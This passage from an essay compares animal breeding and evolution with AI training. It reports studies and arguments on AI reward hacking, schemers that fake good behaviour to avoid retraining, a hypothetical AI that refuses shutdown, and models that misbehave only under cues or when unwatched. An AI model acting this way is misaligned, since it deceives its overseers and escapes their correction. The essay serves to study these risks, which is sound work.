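William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried the second method on hens. In an experiment that began in 1982, he housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group. He reported in 1996 that yearly mortality in the shared cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the third. Over the experiment, yearly egg production rose from 91 to 237 per hen housed, mostly because the hens lived longer.

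Muir's unselected hens lived one to a cage, so the experiment does not show how they would have done in shared cages in the same years. Some of the sudden fall in mortality may have had other causes. In later trials, Muir and his colleagues compared his hens with a commercial strain bred largely on individual performance. When hens with untrimmed beaks shared cages, many more of the commercial hens died. This fits the model, although the breeding histories of the two strains also differed in other ways.

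Housing sisters and half-sisters together probably also helped because, by Hamilton's rule, a hen that injures her relatives reduces the spread of genes she shares with them.

### Beetles that eat their young

In 1976, the biologist Michael Wade published an experiment on population size in flour beetles. He started each population with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment, he started the next round with beetles from the largest populations, and in another, with beetles from the smallest. In a control group, he did not select between populations.

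The selected populations responded within three or four generations, and their sizes sometimes differed from those of the controls by more than 200 per cent. The controls also shrank, from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, because selection between individuals continued within each population.

Some biologists had suggested that selection between groups would produce animals that limit their own breeding for the good of the group. But Wade's follow-up tests found a mixture of causes. The treatments differed in how many eggs the beetles laid, how fast the young developed, how much the adults weighed and how often beetles ate the young.

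The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* cites both the beetles and the hens as failures of selective breeding. He says selecting for small populations produced cannibalism rather than restricted breeding. This oversimplifies the result, since the number of eggs also contributed to the difference in population size. The optimist replies that such results surprise only a breeder who has not thought carefully about what the selection rewards.

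| Experiment | What the breeder wanted | What was scored | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belyaev's foxes | Tame foxes | Reaction to a person | Tame foxes, with disputed side effects |
| Hens selected individually | More eggs | Each hen's own output | Good layers that may harm their cage-mates |
| Muir's hens | Hens that do well together | Performance of a family in one cage | More eggs and fewer deaths |
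| Wade's beetles, small populations | A test of selection between groups | Few adults after 37 days | Small populations, partly through cannibalism |

The bullying hens and the cannibal beetles both did well on the criterion people selected them for. The hens' criterion did not match what the farmer wanted, while the beetles were surprising only in how they met theirs. Both cases are closer to reward hacking than to contraception, where people act against the criterion itself. They are good evidence that engineers should worry about what they score, but little evidence that a system trained on a good score will pursue something else.

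Muir's hen-breeding experiments also weaken the claim that nobody can prevent bad results. Muir knew that hens injured each other, so he scored whole families instead of single birds and got much better results within a few generations. He could do this because the harm was easy to see. If the harm had been hidden, a farmer who counted only eggs might have taken much longer to find the cause.

### Many signals instead of one

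Davis's optimist has another reason to expect fewer surprises from networks than from animals. Natural selection depends only on whether genetic variants spread. Many different sets of desires could therefore have succeeded, and details of the ancestral environment determined which ones people got. Engineers can instead supply billions of examples that each pair an input with the output they want. The optimist calls this dense supervision, as opposed to sparse rewards, and argues that it allows far fewer solutions.

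He would be right about examples that differ in the relevant respects, but a large number of similar ones may add nothing. Take the learner that valued objects at a × door + b × red. When every training object was a red door worth 3, any a and b that added up to 3 gave a loss of zero. A million more red doors would change nothing. One blue door worth 3 makes the loss

(a + b − 3)² + (a − 3)²

which is zero only if a = 3 and b = 0. The learner now values doors and is indifferent to redness. An engineer who suspects a particular proxy can often design an example like this, whereas natural selection never arranged a test to find out whether people wanted sweetness or nutrition.

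Selective breeding has less power to shape animals than training has to shape networks. As the optimist says, breeders depend on traits that some animals already have, and he doesn't expect anyone to breed an animal that speaks perfect English, as language models do.

The pessimist replies that developers then reinforce the model for answers that people like, so its good behaviour may show only that training has made it seem good to them. The optimist answers that this training often includes a penalty for drifting far from the original model, so reinforcement adjusts a system that has already learned to copy human reasoning. This argument assumes that reinforcement supplies only a small part of what the model learns, and it weakens if developers rely more on long tasks with a single reward at the end.

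### Behaviour the breeder never sees

A breeder can select only on differences that show up under the breeding conditions. Natural selection has the same limit. A tiger's orange coat is conspicuous to people, but deer and many other prey animals can't easily tell orange from green. The coat therefore hides the tiger from them, and selection through their eyesight had no way to remove the colour. Similarly, engineers may leave a harmful trait in a system because none of their tests reveals it.

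Some of these conditions are impossible to create during training. Suppose the learner also adds c to the value of a door when its trainer is watching. If the trainer watches every red door and every blue door, training requires

a + b + c = 3 and a + c = 3

Redness still has no effect, because b must be 0, but a can take any value as long as c makes up the difference. Plain gradient descent from zero would give a = 1.5 and c = 1.5, so an unwatched door would be worth only half as much to the learner as a watched one. The trainer could fix this by secretly recording what the learner does when it believes it is alone. But a trainer can't safely test what a system would do with real power over its trainers by giving it that power.

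Unlike foxes, the people in Christiano's thought experiment would presumably know that the friendly ones get to breed. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* warns that they might learn to game the tests until the whole programme went wrong. Selection would then favour people who fake friendliness well, like the schemers Carlsmith describes, along with people who are friendly. Christiano accepts that, at some level of ability, AI systems with a very wide range of motives would score well in training. His argument therefore depends on the breeders being able to detect fakers, even those a little cleverer than the breeders.

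### What a clever dog would want

Many supporters of the breeding comparison find dogs the most encouraging case. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to live and work with humans, and most dogs are affectionate and rarely attack anyone. Davis's optimist imagines breeding dogs for intelligence as well as friendliness. He thinks they would stay roughly loyal as they overtook us and would give humans a share of their interstellar empire, though he would rather leave the world to another generation of humans.

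A dog can love its owner without wanting what the owner wants from life. A much more intelligent dog might think a good world is full of devoted owners who play all day and never go to work. It could try to change people into such owners, or replace them with creatures that made better ones. Most people would hate the result, even though the dog's affection for humans would be sincere.

People are fond of pugs, but they have used their control over breeding to give the dogs faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. Their fondness did not prevent this, partly because the look they found attractive was not good for the dogs.

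A careful breeder could try to avoid this by selecting dogs that respected people's choices, and raising their intelligence only after they passed that test. This is essentially Christiano's proposal. It is harder than Belyaev's experiment because tameness is fairly easy to observe in a cage, while respect for someone's choices matters most when the stronger party disagrees with them. But the breeder would not have to specify everything that makes a human life good. A general willingness to accept correction might be a simpler target, and it would leave room to fix later mistakes.

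Animal experiments could show how far a bred disposition extends beyond the conditions it was selected under. Researchers could test whether foxes bred to be tame in cages stay tame when they meet strangers, are in pain or compete for food, and whether the results depend on how strictly the breeders selected. These experiments would not show whether a breeder can control a creature more intelligent than the breeder, because in every experiment so far the breeder was far more intelligent than the animals.

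## When abilities outgrow the conditions of training

The evolution argument depends on a species changing the conditions it evolved in, because a proxy does little harm while conditions stay as they were. People went from the first farms to the Moon in about 12,000 years, or fewer than 500 generations, and changed most of the conditions their ancestors had evolved in. A fox bred for tameness still lives in much the same kind of cage as its great-grandparents and is no better at escaping.

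A learner's growing abilities can make a proxy matter even if nobody else changes its surroundings. Suppose the maze learner values an object at 1.5 for being a door and another 1.5 for being red, so a red door is worth 3. It then learns to paint boxes red, and each red box is worth 1.5. If it can paint only one box in the time it takes to reach the red door, it heads for the door. If it can paint three, it gets 4.5 by painting and ignores the door, although its values haven't changed. Humans changed their own surroundings by inventing ice cream and the pill, which Byrnes calls a "self-generated distribution shift". In the case of the Nevada butterflies, ranchers changed the meadow.

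### The sharp left turn

The term "sharp left turn" comes from Soares's 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, which uses human history as a precedent for AI. Soares expects some team to build an AI whose skills carry over so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology. It won't need training on its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without selection first weeding out generations of bad rocket engineers. As its abilities grow rapidly, he expects its good behaviour to turn out to be shallow and to fail in the new conditions.

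People now have the concept of genetic fitness, which their ancestors lacked, but they still eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

He illustrates the danger with a fictional company called OpenMind, whose engineers train an AI in video games and simulations. The AI pursues goals that they describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. The engineers conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities spread far beyond the games. It still avoids fooling itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it learned to do in training, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But it is no longer willing to let people shut it down, because being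 switched off would get in the way of almost any goal.

This story assumes that the AI has some other goal that matters more to it than accepting shutdown. If accepting shutdown were one of the AI's main goals, greater ability would help it do that. We can't tell from the human precedent which of the two will result from training.

Soares says an AI could make this leap by rewriting itself, but it wouldn't have to, since humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. To people who expect a series of gradually stronger systems instead, he answers that human machines broke sharply with anything animals had achieved in flying speed, altitude and the weight they could carry. That break was sharp on the timescale of evolution, but hundreds of human lifetimes passed between the first farm and the first aeroplane, so we can't infer from the comparison how much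 warning the builders of an AI would get.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope replied in 2023 that the jump in human abilities had a specific cause that AI training lacks. In most species, each generation learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when it dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes them slightly. Culture let humans pass some of their learning on, so each generation could start from what the last one knew.

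The gain was enormous because brains learn much faster than species evolve. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation. If culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what people learned, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than the genes. Pope also assumes that one brain update is at least as informative as one generation of selection, and the share that culture preserves is a guess. But even if that share were a hundred times smaller, culture would still advance about 1,000 times faster.

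AI training doesn't discard learning in this way. Each step of gradient descent starts from the parameters left by the previous step, and engineers put most of their computing power into one large run instead of millions of short ones. They do train new models from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses several times as much computing power as its predecessor. If each uses four times as much, all the earlier models together used about a third as much as the newest one, so even perfect reuse of their training would add only about a third, which is tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

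Pope says that to repeat the human jump in abilities for the same reasons, developers would have to build a learner whose own learning criterion leaves out what they want, give it billions of times more resources than the process that shapes it, and leave it unsupervised. This extends his earlier argument that networks should be compared to brains rather than genes.

Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly in two ways. AI systems could take over AI research, so that each generation speeds up the creation of the next. They could also gather their own training data, for instance by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly make learning thousands of times faster. Researchers can also experiment with early forms of both. He is more worried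 about systems that gather their own data, because a model gets its values mostly from its data, and repeated training on its own outputs could lead it away from human values.

### What animals pass on

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks this account of evolution is speculative at best. Animals pass on more than their genes in many ways; for example, the young copy their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In some regions of a monkey's brain, about 10 per cent of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which suggests a large capacity for imitation. If brains could already copy behaviour and more copying would have been so valuable, it is odd that it took so long to evolve.

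Kulveit suggests that something else, such as fire, language or the division of labour, may have changed first and made it worthwhile to pass on more culture. We can't find out by comparing children with young chimpanzees, because human genes have had perhaps 10,000 generations to adapt to culture. Someone who reasoned that way about dogs might conclude that people domesticated the ancestors of chihuahuas because those ancestors were already unusually harmless.

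One reply keeps much of Pope's argument but revises its claim about what animals lack. Animals copy each other, but unlike humans, they seldom improve on what they copy and pass on the improvement. Archaeologists in Ivory Coast have found stones that chimpanzees used to crack nuts about 4,300 years ago, and chimpanzees there still crack nuts with stones.

Byrnes makes a similar criticism of Pope. He thinks open-ended progress needs a supply of new ideas, a way of selecting the good ones, and a way of building on those. In his view, Pope explains how people transmit ideas but says too little about how they select and accumulate them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense and keep those.

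On this account, AI systems still have part of the handicap that Pope says training has removed. A language model can work something out during a conversation, but the next conversation starts without the discovery. Kulveit also uses this example to argue that current AI learning is far from efficient. A system that kept its discoveries, discarded the bad ones and built on the rest might improve much faster than present models. But the gain would probably be smaller than it was for humans, because a model already gets most of its knowledge from training, where learning accumulates. Byrnes himself expects the change to be more gradual than a single training run.

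### Does the human jump count as evidence?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defends the comparison in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argues that the two ways Pope leaves open closely resemble what humans did. AI systems that do AI research are like people who work out how to teach others, and AI systems that gather training data are like people who prepare lessons for their children. He also points out that major historical periods have become shorter. Farming societies lasted thousands of years, industrial ones centuries and the information age decades, so a transformation by AI within a few years would continue the pattern. But the pattern partly reflects the choice of milestones, since people divide recent history more finely than the distant past.

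Mowshowitz also objects more generally to the word "no" in Pope's title. He argues that if human abilities had risen slowly and steadily over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, nearly everyone would find this reassuring about AI. He concludes that what we actually observe must be at least somewhat worrying.

He is right about the logic, but the effect could be very small. Pope answered that his explanation makes the human jump almost certain, whether or not learning systems have a general tendency to jump. Suppose someone starts with even odds that there is such a tendency, and that it would have made the human jump certain. The conclusion then depends on how likely the jump was without it:

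| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Probability of a general tendency, given the jump |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 91% |

Pope's argument needs a figure close to the top row. Kulveit's objection makes that hard to defend, because nobody understands the start of human culture well enough to be nearly certain that it had to happen. The human jump is therefore some evidence that abilities can rise suddenly. It would be equally good evidence of this if people had used their new abilities to have as many grandchildren as possible, so the suddenness of the jump is not evidence about what happens to goals.

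### Speed in 2026

Soares's term combines the claim that abilities may rise suddenly with the claim that they will carry over to new conditions better than good behaviour does. Either claim could be true without the other. A system could improve fast and keep its goals, or improve slowly while its behaviour drifted from what its designers wanted.

AI systems now do a good deal of the research that Pope had in mind, but the best available estimate is that this doesn't yet make progress accelerate by itself. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude leads when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and that it worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured.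 *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the ratings also came from Claude. It studied how the company carried out about 15,000 sampled tasks, and a separate Claude model then graded the level of automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate what it would take for progress to keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power. In their model, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms must make further improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster. They estimate that this requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual increase at about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, though they think it is rising and call the calculation rough.

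### Do abilities carry over better than goals?

The main argument that abilities carry over to new conditions better than intended goals do is that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not unintended goals. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky says that "reality hits back" when a prediction is wrong. An agent that believes a door opens inwards will push it, fail and learn from the failure. But suppose an agent wants red things when its trainers meant it to seek doors. If it finds a red box, it gets what it wanted, and nothing in the maze corrects its goal.

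Soares adds that AIs trained in very different ways learn the same lessons about how to think, because accurate beliefs and sensible plans help an AI whatever its purpose. He therefore describes general ability as a well that systems tend to slide into. He calls the goal a system pursues with that ability a "free parameter", and sees no comparable pull towards the goal its designers intended.

Human history fits the claim that evidence corrects beliefs. Doctors gave up the theory that bad air caused cholera because it made wrong predictions about who would fall ill. However, learning that sugar no longer signals scarce nutrition does not take away a person's sweet tooth.

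People's main desires survived the move to modern life, but the link between those desires and genetic fitness weakened, so it is misleading to say that human goals failed to carry over. If training gave a system the goal its designers intended, new abilities would help the system pursue that goal more effectively and would not turn it into a proxy. The danger would then lie mostly in training having produced the wrong goal in the first place, and as the system became more able, that mistake would become easier to see and more harmful.

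A system that keeps learning might also revise its goals. Byrnes worries that new ideas and options will change how an AI understands the things it cares about, so that even a well-chosen goal could come to mean something else. This is a stronger reason to expect trouble, but human history gives it only limited support, because most people's basic desires have lasted through several revolutions in ideas.

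Pope denies that modern people are an example of a system in unfamiliar conditions, because each brain learned in the surroundings it was born into. He regards ancient and modern people as separate training runs with different data. Mowshowitz replies that this is no more comforting, because if values depend so heavily on the details of training, developers who keep changing the data and methods should expect the values of their systems to change too.

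Some researchers expect goals to carry over better than abilities. Byrnes attributes this view to Beren Millidge, who argued in 2024 that it is generally easier to know what people want than how to bring it about. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. An AI that had learned human preferences could likewise judge plans far beyond its ability to carry out, and ask when it was unsure.

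This is a good reason to expect capable systems to *understand* what people want in new situations, but the pessimists doubt that the systems will act on that understanding. Soares said in advance that language models that answer moral questions well would not reassure him. He writes that chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, but that this is no reason to think more intelligent chimpanzees would be more willing than squirrels to give up their hunger for the sake of fitness.

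Pope proposes a more direct test. He lists eight methods for making AI systems behave well and eleven technical advances that made them more capable. Researchers could pick one of each at random, apply the advance, and measure whether the safety method works less well afterwards. Pope expects no serious conflict between any pair. He predicts that most problems will need only ordinary engineering, such as adjusting the settings of a model's reward training when it gains the ability to look things up. He makes an exception for methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure, which researchers may have to reinvent for each new design.

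This test's great advantage is that people can run it now. But all eleven advances came from human researchers who remained in charge of the next round of training. The advances are therefore weak evidence about a system that finds options its trainers never considered and acts on them before anyone can respond.

The speed at which abilities grow matters to goals mainly because it limits the time for correction. Mowshowitz notes that natural selection restrained human culture more effectively when culture changed slowly. Celibate religious communities stayed small, but ways of life with very few children can now spread much faster than selection acts against them. Soares accepts that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than evolution did. A gradual rise in ability would give them more opportunities to find a bad goal, provided the system didn't hide it.

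Soares admits that his view is hard to test in advance. He writes that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or seeing AI systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't say beforehand which levels.

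Researchers can test the mechanism on a small scale, for instance by moving the agent trained on red doors to an unfamiliar maze. If it wanders about or walks into walls, its abilities have failed and it can do little harm. But if it ignores a blue door and takes the shortest route to a red box, it has kept its abilities and is using them to pursue the wrong goal.

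## What trained AI systems show about learned goals

Researchers have tested what trained agents pursue by placing them in unfamiliar video game levels. The best-known case is CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

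The agents learned to finish these levels well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but earns little reward because it pursues a different goal. Here the learned goal seems to have been moving right, which in training was a perfect proxy for reaching the coin.

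An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it doesn't show that the agent had partly learned to want coins. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by working out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often, so they may not have been wholly indifferent to it.

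A little variety in training made a large difference. When the coin was placed at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents were far more likely to go for it in the test, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level also collected coins in the left and middle, where they had never seen one. One blue door had a similar effect on the learner that valued doors and redness.

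Variety in training doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner during training. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until that region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer the cheese's exact location.

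### Which proxy an agent learns

These experiments show directly that gradient descent can produce a learned goal that differs from the training criterion. They are less useful for predicting which goal a system will learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network or the training method.

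"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that agents are likely to learn proxies that are simpler than the real goal or that give more frequent feedback. It compares this to evolution and gives food and love as examples of human proxies. Its closest parallel to the human sweet tooth is a game with keys and chests. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Some also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they were already carrying.

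Keys were scarce during training and plentiful afterwards, much as sugar was scarce during human evolution and is plentiful now. The agents in this game also didn't pursue only one goal, since they opened some chests along the way.

Different parts of a single agent may learn different goals. The training method used in CoinRun has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, and the highest to standing against the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's estimate then fell. The actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

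What counts as having a goal at all is a further difficulty. Langosco and colleagues answer it by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal:

p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | R) × p(R)

Here R is a possible goal, p(R) is how plausible that goal was beforehand, and p(τ | R) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to take path τ. Σ adds this up over all the goals on the list. A similar sum over possible sets of fixed habits covers the other explanation, that the agent was following habits. The researchers tried this on a small grid. For an agent that went to the place where its target used to be, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was 0.9999. For an agent that got stuck when they moved its starting point, it was 0.07. The researchers say the sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments, and a language model that writes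 about every subject works in a very large one.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Engineers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, an experiment they first reported in 2025 and describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Each answer in the training set was code with a security flaw and no comment about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks.

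The fine-tuned model also changed in ways unrelated to code. When the researchers asked it a set of open questions, such as what to do when bored or how to make money quickly, it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The rate rose to about 50 per cent with the later GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

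Control experiments by Betley and colleagues help explain this change. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change this way. In the original tests, models trained on the same insecure code also did not change this way if the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The user's request therefore made the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the assistant's apparent intent in the examples, since an assistant seems malicious if it supplies flawed code without a warning to a user who didn't ask for it.

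Other groups have found the effect after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, and a very small trainable addition to a model is enough to produce it. Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had been through only the first stage of training, on text, so it doesn't depend on the later training that makes a model a helpful assistant.

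Emergent misalignment doesn't fit the examples of sugar and contraception well. CoinRun agents learned to move right because doing so led to the coin, but praising Nazis never helped a model write insecure code, so it wasn't a proxy for the training criterion. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. It looks more like the effect described by Lande's equation, in which selection for longer legs also lengthens arms because the two traits vary together. A language model may have learned from text that people who sabotage software also tend to do other harm, so training that strengthens one kind of behaviour strengthens the other.

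The size and direction of the effect surprised the people who discovered it, but later work suggests that it is partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity as they read the test questions before fine-tuning, and used it to predict, to some extent, how well aligned their answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and stay better behaved, but found no strong examples. Such schedules may still exist, but changing the training path had less effect here than in the small learner that could end with any mixture of doors and redness.

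### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Adding harmless examples to the training set works as a remedy on ordinary tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested it by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the usual questions once plainly and once with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Model and share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
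|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the plain questions, even a model trained on data that was 90 per cent insecure code looked almost harmless. The cue need not involve code. Dubiński and colleagues trained another GPT-4o model on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7 per cent of the time when asked about a fishing trip.

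Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code had the same weakness. Even after 10,000 extra examples, some models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a question contained a cue. The models trained on insecure code for teaching were also more misaligned than they had seemed. GPT-4.1 gave many misaligned answers when the questions resembled its training prompts.

These models behaved like the learner that valued a door more when its trainer was watching, with a standard test in place of the trainer. They had apparently learned to behave badly in one kind of context and well in others, though nothing suggests that they were hiding anything. The remedies still helped somewhat, since they also tended to reduce misbehaviour when the cue was present.

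The details are hard to predict. On average, more insecure code in the mixture led to more misaligned answers after the Python instruction. But for some questions, the rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models to check that this pattern was not due to chance.

### When a model learns to cheat

People supplied the bad examples in these experiments, but a model in reinforcement learning can find its own by discovering that a trick earns as much reward as an honest solution. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks where the tricks worked. Models that learned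 to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

The same researchers found that they could reduce the wider misconduct by changing the training prompt, a method called *inoculation prompting*. They told the model, for example, that cheating was allowed on these tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating is now something that an obedient assistant might do, so learning it has less effect on the model's behaviour elsewhere. A breeder who selects hens for egg production can't use instructions to limit the pecking that comes with it.

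In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated the work with models that anyone can download. When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to use them under most settings. When the models knew about the tricks only from about 70,000 invented documents, the two from the Olmo family learned to cheat, but the two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family did not.

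Misconduct spread much less consistently than cheating did. The researchers gave each model six tests of misalignment and averaged the results. For the Olmo models that learned about the tricks from documents, the figures were:

| Model and run | Average over six tests | Score on the test called "Frame Colleague" |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
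| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the misconduct appeared in one test. Without that test, the worst model's average would be 2.4 per cent. Some of the misconduct also had other causes. Reading the documents had already raised Olmo 32B's misconduct score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found with its own model. Olmo 7B drifted slightly towards misalignment even when it got the same training with the tricks disabled. In a version that combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model ended up better behaved than before.

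The effect of changing the prompt is also uncertain outside Anthropic. A reader of the British study pointed out that the prompt asking the model to cheat led to the highest average misalignment, which seems to contradict the original result. The researchers agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much.

Dubiński and colleagues tested the method by training models on examples written in advance instead of using reinforcement learning. The method removed the misbehaviour from standard tests, but prompts that resembled the training prompt could bring it back, even if they had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's training probably had both features, so its models may be less affected.

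The evidence that learned cheating can spread is therefore reasonably good, but how far it spreads varies a lot between models and even between runs. The rate in one experiment often would not have predicted the rate in another.

### Following a motive through training

Two models can cheat on the same task for different reasons, and training scores only what they do. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to reason about this, called the *behavioral selection model*. They consider what a possible motive would cause an AI to do in training, and then how far those actions would cause the motive to be kept, so that it still influences the AI once people use it. A motive that leads to high reward will tend to be kept. So will one that makes the AI act in ways that persuade developers to release it, even if the AI sometimes gets less reward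 as a result.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motive that can do as well as possible by this standard. *Fitness-seekers* want to be kept, or something very close to that, such as reward. *Schemers*, the type that worried Carlsmith, want to be kept only as a means to something else, usually long-term power. The third family is a mixture of drives that each work well in the training tasks, such as making tests pass and agreeing with users. Together, these drives can produce the same high scores, although none of them aims at reward.

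A small calculation shows why training can't select among a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a mixture of drives. Suppose each of these starts with 1 per cent of the influence over a model's behaviour, and an honest wish to help the user starts with the other 97 per cent. Some tasks can be won by cheating, and every motive except the honest one leads the model to cheat. Suppose each round of training therefore multiplies the influence of the other three, relative to the honest one, by 1.1. After 50 rounds, each of the three has 26 per cent and the honest motive has 22. Further training would reduce the honest share almost to nothing and leave the other three equal.

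If the fitness-seeker had started with twice as much influence as the schemer, it would still have had twice as much at the end. Which motive ends up with the most influence then depends on the starting point and on what is easy for the network to learn. Real training is messier, because a network may not contain separate motives with fixed shares of influence.

The calculation also suggests why inoculation prompting might work. If the prompt permits cheating, an honest assistant can cheat without disobeying anyone, so it is no longer at a disadvantage and the factor of 1.1 becomes 1.

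Redwood Research suggests that training may reinforce the goal of a fitness-seeker or a schemer more widely than a drive that helps on only a few tasks, because each has a single goal that applies to every task. But a schemer also needs to remember why it is scoring well. Training never uses the thought "stop doing this when it no longer helps my plan", so that thought might fade, leaving an AI that wants to score well for its own sake. These are arguments about plausibility, and no experiment has yet measured how strong the effects are.

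The differences would show in behaviour outside training. Developers might sincerely offer an AI full control over its own training, inside a sealed computer, to see whether it would set its reward to the maximum.

| Motive | Why it scores well in training | Likely response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker that wants reward | It wants the score | Accept, if it believes the offer |
| Schemer | Developers might otherwise change or withdraw it | Decline, to avoid exposing itself |
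| Mixture of drives | Its drives suit the training tasks | Depends on the drives |

The test has an obvious weakness, since an AI has little reason to trust people who could interrupt it and retrain it. It would also miss some fitness-seekers. Reward is only one of the things close to being kept. Another is the return from a single action, which adds up the rewards that follow it and counts later ones for less:

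return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

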